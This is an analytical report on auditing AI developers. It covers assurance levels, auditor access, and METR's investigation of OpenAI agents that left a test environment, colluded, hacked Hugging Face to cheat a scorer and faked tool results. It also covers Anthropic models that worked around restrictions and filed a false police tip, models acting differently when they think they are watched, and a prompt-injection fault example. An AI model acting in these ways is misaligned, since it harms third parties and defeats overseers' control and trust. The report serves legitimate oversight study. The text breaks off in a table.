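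Parts of AAL-3 need no new technology. Inspectors already work inside large banks and American nuclear plants. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and promised them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". He also quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects evaluators who have a desk at the company and join its staff for Friday drinks to become friends with the people they should criticise. Rotating the evaluators would probably reduce that risk, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

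### When a finding should expire

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's filter blocks 99 of 100 requests for attack code. Two weeks later the developer relaxes the filter because it was also blocking legitimate security researchers. The finding is still true of the old settings, but anyone who applies it to the current product will be misled.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company makes the model available. If one of these changes materially, the finding should lose its status or carry a warning until someone reviews it. Like Gomez and colleagues, they would review governance at long intervals and automatically monitor fast-changing settings, such as filters. They add that a new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review.

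This is a better design than a certificate with a fixed expiry date, but there is no agreement on what counts as a material change. Somebody also has to notice the change. At AAL-1 that will usually be the company, which has a reason to call a change minor if the alternative is another $300,000 audit. Outsiders can detect some changes to a model's weights by repeatedly sending it the same queries. Researchers have rarely studied whether outsiders could detect a new filter or system prompt in the same way.

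A finding can also go out of date even when the developer changes nothing, because users find new uses for a system and the data it receives shifts. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as continuous statistical monitoring, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. For hiring software, this could mean recalculating the impact ratio as new applicants arrive and including a margin of error, which New York City does not require.

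Continuous monitoring requires an agreed limit. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others, and the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. An automated auditing tool later confirmed both claims, because each side had used a different definition of fairness. "Safe" is even less well defined than "fair", so continuous monitoring will probably work for hiring software long before it works for frontier models.

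### Whether queries can replace access

The Assurance Levels generally treat deeper access as giving greater confidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much difference it makes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They note that developers resist granting access because they want to protect trade secrets and privacy, and that the outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach could not query the main model involved.

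The researchers simulated each auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, that learned to do one audit task. They varied how far into the model the probe could access, how many queries it had, and its number of parameters, which represented the auditor's computing capacity. They ran each combination 64 times.

| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
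| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A difference of 0.10 would mean, for example, selecting 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, going from the fewest queries to the most reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can measure a fairness gap from the model's outputs without knowing how the model produced them.

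In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose the substitute input to be as similar as possible to the original while producing the opposite decision with similar confidence. A developer might do this to hide discrimination, for example by answering a query about a woman the model rejected with the result for a nearly identical applicant it accepted.

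The score is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe given only the final decision stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other settings, access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08. The last hidden layer, which is the intermediate stage of the calculation nearest the output, added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it preserved details of the query that later layers discarded. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to more than the decision.

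For the third task, the researchers used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and reply but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 that probes reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. It was 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

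Queries and computing power can largely replace access when the auditor is measuring a fairness gap. They can partly replace it in lie detection, where extra transcripts compensated for the missing layers in one of the four language models, Mistral. They cannot replace it at all for an auditor who sees only final decisions and suspects the developer of swapping those decisions. A developer could reasonably refuse white-box access for a New York bias audit if it allowed the auditor plenty of queries. But the fairness result assumes that the answers are honest. If they are not, more queries will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

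The figures would not carry over to real audits. The small classifiers had five inputs and learned from artificial data. In the first two tasks, the probes trained on more than 1,000 models for which the researchers already knew the right answer, a collection that no working auditor has. An auditor could measure a fairness gap by subtracting one average from the other, so a larger probe may have helped partly because the neural network had to learn subtraction. In the second task, the dishonest developer handed over genuine internal values from the wrong input. A developer that forged those values too might be much harder to catch.

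The lie-detection results come from full-sized models, but they generalise poorly to new kinds of lie. With the most data and access, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, the probes for two of the models performed close to chance, and extra training transcripts often lowered the scores. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor looking for spontaneous deception should expect scores well below 0.99.

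Language models may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko describes experiments by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, that changed who a model believed it was talking to but kept the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI laboratory staff. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not. Extra queries will not correct for the change in behaviour if the model recognises the auditor every time.

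### An independent auditor who relies on the company's logs

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit of an AI agent on three separate scales, each from 0 to 3.

- **Who controls the auditor.** An agent or team that reviews its own work scores 0, a separate firm that the auditee pays scores 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays scores 3 if it has enforceable access.
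- **Shared systems.** If the auditor uses AI, it may have the same blind spots as the system it is auditing. The same model and tools score 0, and no shared AI components score 3. If either side refuses to disclose its systems, the score cannot exceed 1.
- **Evidence.** The agent's own account scores 0 and logs that the provider controls score 1. Signed logs score 2 if an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint of them, which would reveal later changes. Records that secure hardware produces and vouches for score 3.

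The lowest score becomes the grade for the whole audit, on the reasoning that someone who wants an undeserved clean result needs to defeat only one safeguard.

In one example, an AI agent compares a company's invoices with its purchase orders and flags any that don't match. A regulator appoints and pays the auditor, who checks the agent's work with a different vendor's model and a fixed set of rules. The auditor scores 3 for both independence and separate systems. But all the evidence comes from logs that the company's provider keeps and could alter, so both the evidence and the audit as a whole score 1.

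Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the agent and this auditor's model each miss 10 per cent of faults, and that 5 per cent of those misses have a common cause. They calculate that about 1.4 per cent of all faults would then get past both, so the auditor would miss about 14 per cent of the faults the agent missed.

| Fault | Chance of discovery with the provider's logs | With signed, witnessed logs |
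|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent flagging an invoice | 86% | 86% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payment details | 100% | 100% |
| Someone at the company edits the log afterwards | 0% | 100% |
| The agent secretly coordinates with the auditor's AI | 0% | 86% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real audit. The zeros come from assuming that the last two faults leave no trace in an ordinary log. A sensible auditor would also ask the suppliers for their copies of the invoices and the bank for its payment records, neither of which the company can edit. This costs much less than new logging hardware, but it works only where outsiders keep their own records.

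The example is still a good argument against treating independence as a property of the auditor alone. On these scales, an Illinois auditor paid by the developer would score 2 for control, but the audit would score 1 if it relied on files that the developer could edit. However, readers need all three scores, because the single grade leaves out a lot. In the same model, an in-house team with different systems and hardware-backed records also gets a 1, yet it has at least a 52 per cent chance of finding each of the four faults.

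An authentic record may still be incomplete, for instance if the software stopped saving a long file halfway through. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state, for each important record, whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary query access to work out features of a model, extract its training data or train an imitation. Deeper access could reveal more, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another.

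The objection applies much more to some kinds of access than to others. A copy of the weights would be disastrous in the wrong hands, but a competitor would learn very little from an interview about who can stop a release. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. If he is right, some of the most valuable access is also among the least dangerous to grant.

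Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors handle sensitive material at the company's offices or on monitored devices. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where the knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. Developers could also split the secrets among several auditors, although that makes it harder for anyone to judge the company as a whole. The auditor's test questions need protection too, since a developer that sees them could train its model on them. OpenMined, a maker of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a system that hides each side's secrets from the other, but so far only on small models outside commercial use.

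Security is a stronger reason for caution, because every additional person with access is another target for spies. This risk justifies keeping the weights on the developer's premises and vetting the auditors, but it is a poor reason to refuse an audit, since weak security is one of the problems an auditor might find.

The cost looks manageable for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2 per cent of its revenue, although Brundage and colleagues describe their estimates as very uncertain and staff time could add a good deal. The cost would be a much heavier burden for a start-up with a frontier model and hardly any revenue. If audits stayed voluntary, responsible companies would bear costs that careless rivals avoid, which is an argument for requiring audits of everyone.

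### A few hundred specialists

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum's eight founding members were all in the United States and Britain. Brundage and colleagues thought there were enough people to cover most developers at the lower levels, but not to audit all of them at the highest. The six companies that have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 will recruit from much the same group of people.

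Chiodo argues that these teams need an expert for every role on the development team. Few organisations could manage that alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology and computer security and take responsibility for the result. They also want to train academics and graduate students, and to let people who have recently left a developer do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. To keep standards up, they propose accreditation and an overseer like the one for US financial auditors.

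Legal risk could make the shortage worse. An audit firm is usually far smaller than its client, and a lawsuit over a critical report could ruin the firm. Some firms may sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which need audits the most. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Legislators would have to draft it carefully, or people harmed by an AI system might be unable to sue either the developer or the auditor.

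Auditors could also hand more of the work to AI, but AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers' misses have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave roughly two independent opinions, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would still be worth little more than two. Those judges were rating text rather than auditing companies, so the correlation may differ in an audit. AI can certainly help an auditor read a million documents, but adding more AI reviewers is unlikely to make up for a lack of human specialists.

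### The suppliers that the levels leave out

Brundage and colleagues place their audits "upstream" in the supply chain because a flaw in a frontier model can affect every product built on it. They add that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. The same reasoning applies to the companies one step further upstream, whose workers label the data and rate the model's answers, but the proposal does not extend it to them.

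An AAL-2 auditor sees part of the training data, and an AAL-3 auditor can see all of it. But neither the descriptions of the levels nor the proposal's list of more than 30 kinds of access mentions data-work companies, their labelling instructions or their workers' pay and conditions. Even at the highest level, where auditors would take chips apart to look for tampering, they would have no specific duty to contact the firm that labelled the data.

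This is odd, because one of the proposal's models is food safety, where testing starts with raw milk at the farm. Labelling errors can affect the risks that the levels do cover. If tired or badly instructed workers marked dangerous answers as harmless, a filter trained on their labels might let similar answers through. Testing the filter could reveal the failure, but the auditor would need the instructions and the workers' account to explain it. The access list includes "external inquiries" with outside parties, which an auditor could use to contact a labelling company. Whether that company answered would depend on its contract with the developer.

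## The outside investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Goyal and colleagues call this the only outside investigation of the breach. No law set its terms, so OpenAI and the investigators negotiated them.

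Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and was on contract to METR. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, with a shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

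### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded everything else, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion reached, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

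OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July, as does *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The full report gives 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

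The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

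The original plan was a single two-day visit, but the investigators made three visits totaling six days, mainly because they kept finding gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the data |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | More about the agents' reasoning, but also that most of the relevant activity was missing |
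| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account, including the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages between agents and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages and estimated that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied the larger set, in which the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

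This was the best piece of auditing in the inquiry. Anyone who relies on records chosen by the auditee needs a way to test whether those records are complete. Here the test changed the result, because the investigators would have missed the falsified records if they had stopped after the planned two days.

### Findings and open questions

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

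At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message records, because OpenAI copied those records after the agents had gained control of more of its network. A little under a tenth of the agents' activity was missing, and nobody could tell the investigators why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

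A more serious problem was that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. They did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too much for three people to read.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it sound harmless. The Sol agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to check the summary, replied that the first might have *overstated* the concern. METR saw no sign that either was lying but was not confident it would have noticed. On the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for systems shared between auditor and auditee, this reliance on Sol agents would score at or near zero. If OpenAI had allowed another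 company's model to see the transcripts, having it repeat a sample of the analysis would have been a useful check.

### The inquiry judged as an audit

The investigation did not assess OpenAI against any criteria. All seven questions were about what happened or why, and none was about whether OpenAI met a requirement. OpenAI's published safety framework could have supplied one. METR accurately calls its work an investigation. The closest accounting equivalent is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an accountant carries out steps that the client has accepted, reports the factual findings and gives no assurance. This is a legitimate service as long as nobody mistakes it for an audit.

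The investigation's scope was its weakest part, because METR had no mandate to check the OpenAI statements that matter most for holding the company responsible. In those statements, OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. It also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. The 5 July response fell within the agreed dates but outside the agreed questions.

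According to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach, which is further evidence that management deserved attention. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its understanding of the incident, but helping a company get its account right is a different job from auditing the company and publishing a conclusion about it.

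The investigators had good access for the questions they were asked. They read the agents' unedited reasoning, which few outsiders see, and OpenAI raised the limits on how fast they could analyse it. They could not query the main model, but this mattered less because they would have needed queries mostly to learn whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, a question the agreement excluded.

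**Independence.** METR worked without a fee, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. However, it acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It was also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and it admits that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission supports Bak-Coleman's point that evaluators can depend on developers for future invitations as well as for payment.

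The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, METR could open the report with its own statement that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Illinois should adopt the practice of including an auditor's statement, since its law has only the developer describe redactions.

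### What a financial auditor does about a limited scope

Suppose a company refuses to let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse. Under international auditing standards, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction, then raises it with the board and looks for other evidence, such as delivery records. If that fails and the possible error is important but confined to the stock, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for possible errors in the stock figure. If the missing evidence could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor either withdraws from the audit or issues a disclaimer, declining to give any opinion. If management proposes such a severe restriction before the work starts, the auditor should normally refuse the job.

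A narrow assignment is not a restriction in this sense. A company may hire an accountant to examine only its stock, provided the report doesn't imply anything about the rest. The OpenAI inquiry had both features. Its subject was narrow, and even within that subject some of the evidence was missing or hard to verify. An equivalent statement on the first page might have read:

> OpenAI limited this inquiry to its agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July 2026. We give no conclusion on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether it acted properly on earlier warnings, or whether it has fixed the causes. We qualify our findings on the agents' behaviour because some of the relevant activity is missing from our records and an AI model that took part in the incident did most of the analysis.

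METR's report already contains nearly all of these facts and puts the main exclusions near the front, so a careful reader would not be misled. But OpenAI's statement mentions an independent investigation of "model alignment issues" without listing what the investigation left out. If the company had to reproduce a standard disclaimer whenever it cited the investigation, the limits would be harder to miss.

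### The case for a fast, narrow inquiry

METR published its report four weeks after agreeing the terms. Other developers run similar tests, and OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable capabilities soon, so a partial account in August was probably more useful to those developers than a full one the next year. People also still remembered the events clearly. A wider inquiry would have needed internal emails and interviews with executives, and lawyers would have argued over each of them. OpenAI had no duty to invite anyone, and stricter demands might have led to no inquiry at all. The terms also proved more flexible than they looked, since OpenAI agreed to two further visits and eventually supplied most of the data the investigators wanted.

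These are good reasons to start with a narrow inquiry, but they don't explain why a wider one shouldn't follow or why the company needed such a broad right to redact. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blames OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, and suggests that legislation could impose this on AI companies after sufficiently severe incidents.

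The NTSB's process is also an answer to the argument about speed. The board normally publishes a short preliminary report within about a month, then takes a year or more to establish the probable cause. METR's report would have made a very good preliminary report. The NTSB can also compel people to hand over evidence, and it decides what its reports contain.

### Why California did not require a report

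California's SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues say the law defines these narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents injured nobody and were taking part in an evaluation.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement anyway on 21 July, a day after linking its agents to the breach. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. A legal deadline would hardly have sped up OpenAI's disclosure, because its alarm did not go off until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. A reporting duty would mainly have helped by letting officials decide what the report had to contain. A class-action lawsuit over the breach, which Duball also mentions, may reveal some of what the inquiry excluded, since courts can order a company to produce documents.

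### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

Late detection was also the problem at Anthropic. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

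In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their criticism was fair, because a model that files false evidence could send detectives after an innocent person, and only Anthropic could have warned them that the tip came from a machine.

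Anthropic's disclosure covers a much wider range of activity than METR's investigation, since it is not confined to one incident or to questions agreed in advance. But it is the company's own account, so readers have to trust that Anthropic searched its records properly and judged the impact fairly. An outside auditor could check the search much as METR checked OpenAI's transcripts, by randomly sampling the models' contacts with real websites and seeing how many of the improper ones Anthropic had found.

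The federal government reacted quickly to another incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and that the incident prompted the first action by a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

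### The White House commitments

The six companies that will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 first agreed to independent audits in September, in a four-point accord with the White House. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies met with the task force on 3 December and set dates for the accord's commitments.

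| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an external auditor; announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the companies' own standards are due. An auditor who starts in early January may have only the accord's general language to audit against, and by February could be judging a company by whatever modest rules it has just written for itself.

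The scope is also unclear. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has both the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety". Companies normally do this monitoring themselves, every day. If the auditor does it too, someone else will have to audit the monitoring. The promised controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which would cover the Hugging Face breach. But the statement does not commit the companies to having anyone examine how managers respond to early warnings.

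The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. A developer could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December for a six-day inquiry into a single incident, with the questions agreed in advance and a right to redact the result.

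## The EU AI Act: human oversight and how an audit can test it

The White House commitments apply to six large technology companies. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on firms that build products on other companies' models and on organisations that use those products. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, these duties include human oversight. An audit can test whether the overseers improve the decisions.

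The Act became law in 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

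A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so a firm that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the oversight rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Most software changes often enough that the exemption shouldn't last long, but providers have a reason to call every change minor.

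### Five abilities

Under the oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the firm that sells the system under its name) must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Either way, the overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". If a retailer uses software to rank applicants for shop-manager jobs, the overseers would be its recruiters.

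Recruiters need to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. If it handles foreign qualifications badly, the provider should say so in the instructions, and the tool should ideally flag applications that list them. An auditor can ask recruiters to name the tool's known weaknesses from memory.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An on-screen warning might satisfy the wording, but people who know about the bias can still have it. It would probably help more to have recruiters give their own view of an applicant before the tool shows its score.

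To interpret the output correctly, a recruiter has to know whether a score of 82 estimates how well the applicant fits the job or means only that she ranked above 82 per cent of the others. In a weak batch, an applicant could rank that high and still fit the job poorly.

Overseers must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output. The auditor should check how much extra work an override creates for the recruiter. If accepting a ranking takes one click but changing it requires a written justification to a manager, the design discourages changes even though the system allows them.

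Finally, they must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. For a hiring tool, a safe state presumably means that pending applications wait for a person instead of being rejected automatically.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though these are the fields where a false match can do the most damage.

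### What the employer must do

Article 14 concerns what the system allows people to do, so a provider could comply even if no recruiter ever uses the override function. *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the retailer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

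Deployers may not realise how much of this is their job. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who helps such organisations prepare, lists "That is the vendor's job" among the misconceptions. The 2026 amendments may add to the confusion, because they relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy but left Article 26 unchanged. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A general AI course for all staff could satisfy the literacy duty and still leave the retailer without a competent overseer.

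Neither article specifies how many of a system's mistakes an overseer must catch. As with New York City's bias audits, there is no pass mark, so an auditor has to choose one and disclose it. The Commission could set one in its guidelines on the Act, which under the amendments must cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, already has its own *Human oversight guideline*.

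### Which systems an outsider checks

A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers human oversight among other requirements, before it sells a high-risk system. Article 43 and the 2026 amendments determine whether the provider carries out the assessment itself or a notified body does. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

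| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The other uses in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and justice | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body |

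When a biometric system needs outside assessment and police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. Machinery used to belong in the table's last row, but the amendments moved it out, and the Commission will add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

So the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It has good reason to gather evidence on self-assessment soon, because there will be no independent assessments to compare with the providers' own.

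Article 17, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System*, requires the provider to have a quality management system that includes written procedures for design, conformity assessment and managing modifications. Under *Annex VII*, when a notified body is involved, it examines this system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance.

BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced a European standard for AI quality management systems in July 2026. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard can have legal effect under the Act. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. Compliance with the standard, like the ISO certificate,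 would be weak evidence about the tool itself.

Even a notified body would not see how a retailer oversees the system, because it assesses the system before sale, when no retailer has yet assigned a recruiter to it. The Act does not require anyone to audit the retailer afterwards, although public authorities can investigate.

The amendments do create one kind of auditor that the company does not choose. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect the provider's premises, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors. If a large AI developer sold its own recruitment tool, an auditor working for the AI Office could examine it. But a national authority would still supervise the retailer's recruiters, so no single supervisor would be responsible for both the tool and the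 people overseeing it.

### "A human reviews each decision, so no audit is needed"

An audit can test whether oversight works, for instance by measuring how many of the tool's mistakes recruiters correct. Oversight also supplies evidence for the audit, such as a record of which rankings recruiters changed and why. Neither can replace the other, because recruiters can act on each application as it comes in, while an auditor can look at a whole year of decisions together.

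An employer may still feel that an audit is redundant if a human reviews each decision. The argument needs five premises:

1. A person really does review every decision.
2. The reviewer can tell when the tool is wrong.
3. The reviewer has the time, authority and motive to overrule it.
4. The reviewer seldom overrules it when it is right.
5. Every serious fault is visible in an individual case.

Many employers could not even claim that a person reviews every decision. If the tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30, the tool has in effect rejected the other 470 without human review.

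*Telling when the tool is wrong.* A recruiter may later discover that a person they hired was a poor manager, but will almost never learn that a rejected applicant would have been a good one. Without that feedback, it is hard for recruiters to get better at spotting the tool's mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a human reviewer may miss the same cases as an AI system, even though the two share no components, because some cases are difficult.

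Human oversight depends on the reviewer's time, authority and motive. A recruiter with 200 applications to review in three hours has 54 seconds for each. A manager who praises fast work makes the recruiter less likely to stop and disagree.

Human oversight assumes that reviewers will leave right decisions alone. People tend to forget this, because an override looks like proof that the reviewer is paying attention. But overriding right decisions can make useful oversight harmful.

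*Faults visible in one case.* A bias against women may appear only in the totals, even if each rejection looks defensible.

All five premises are factual claims about the employer's own staff and software. Checking them means collecting evidence and comparing it with a standard, which is an audit if the person doing it is reasonably independent. The argument that an audit is unnecessary therefore assumes that the employer would pass one. The argument is stronger for small employers. A café owner who reads all twelve applications herself, and uses the tool only to sort them, has little reason to pay an auditor.

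### How careful reviewers can add errors

In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 2,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers correct 60 of those mistakes, but they also wrongly reverse 95 (5 per cent) of the 1,900 right decisions.

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reverse |
|---|---|---|
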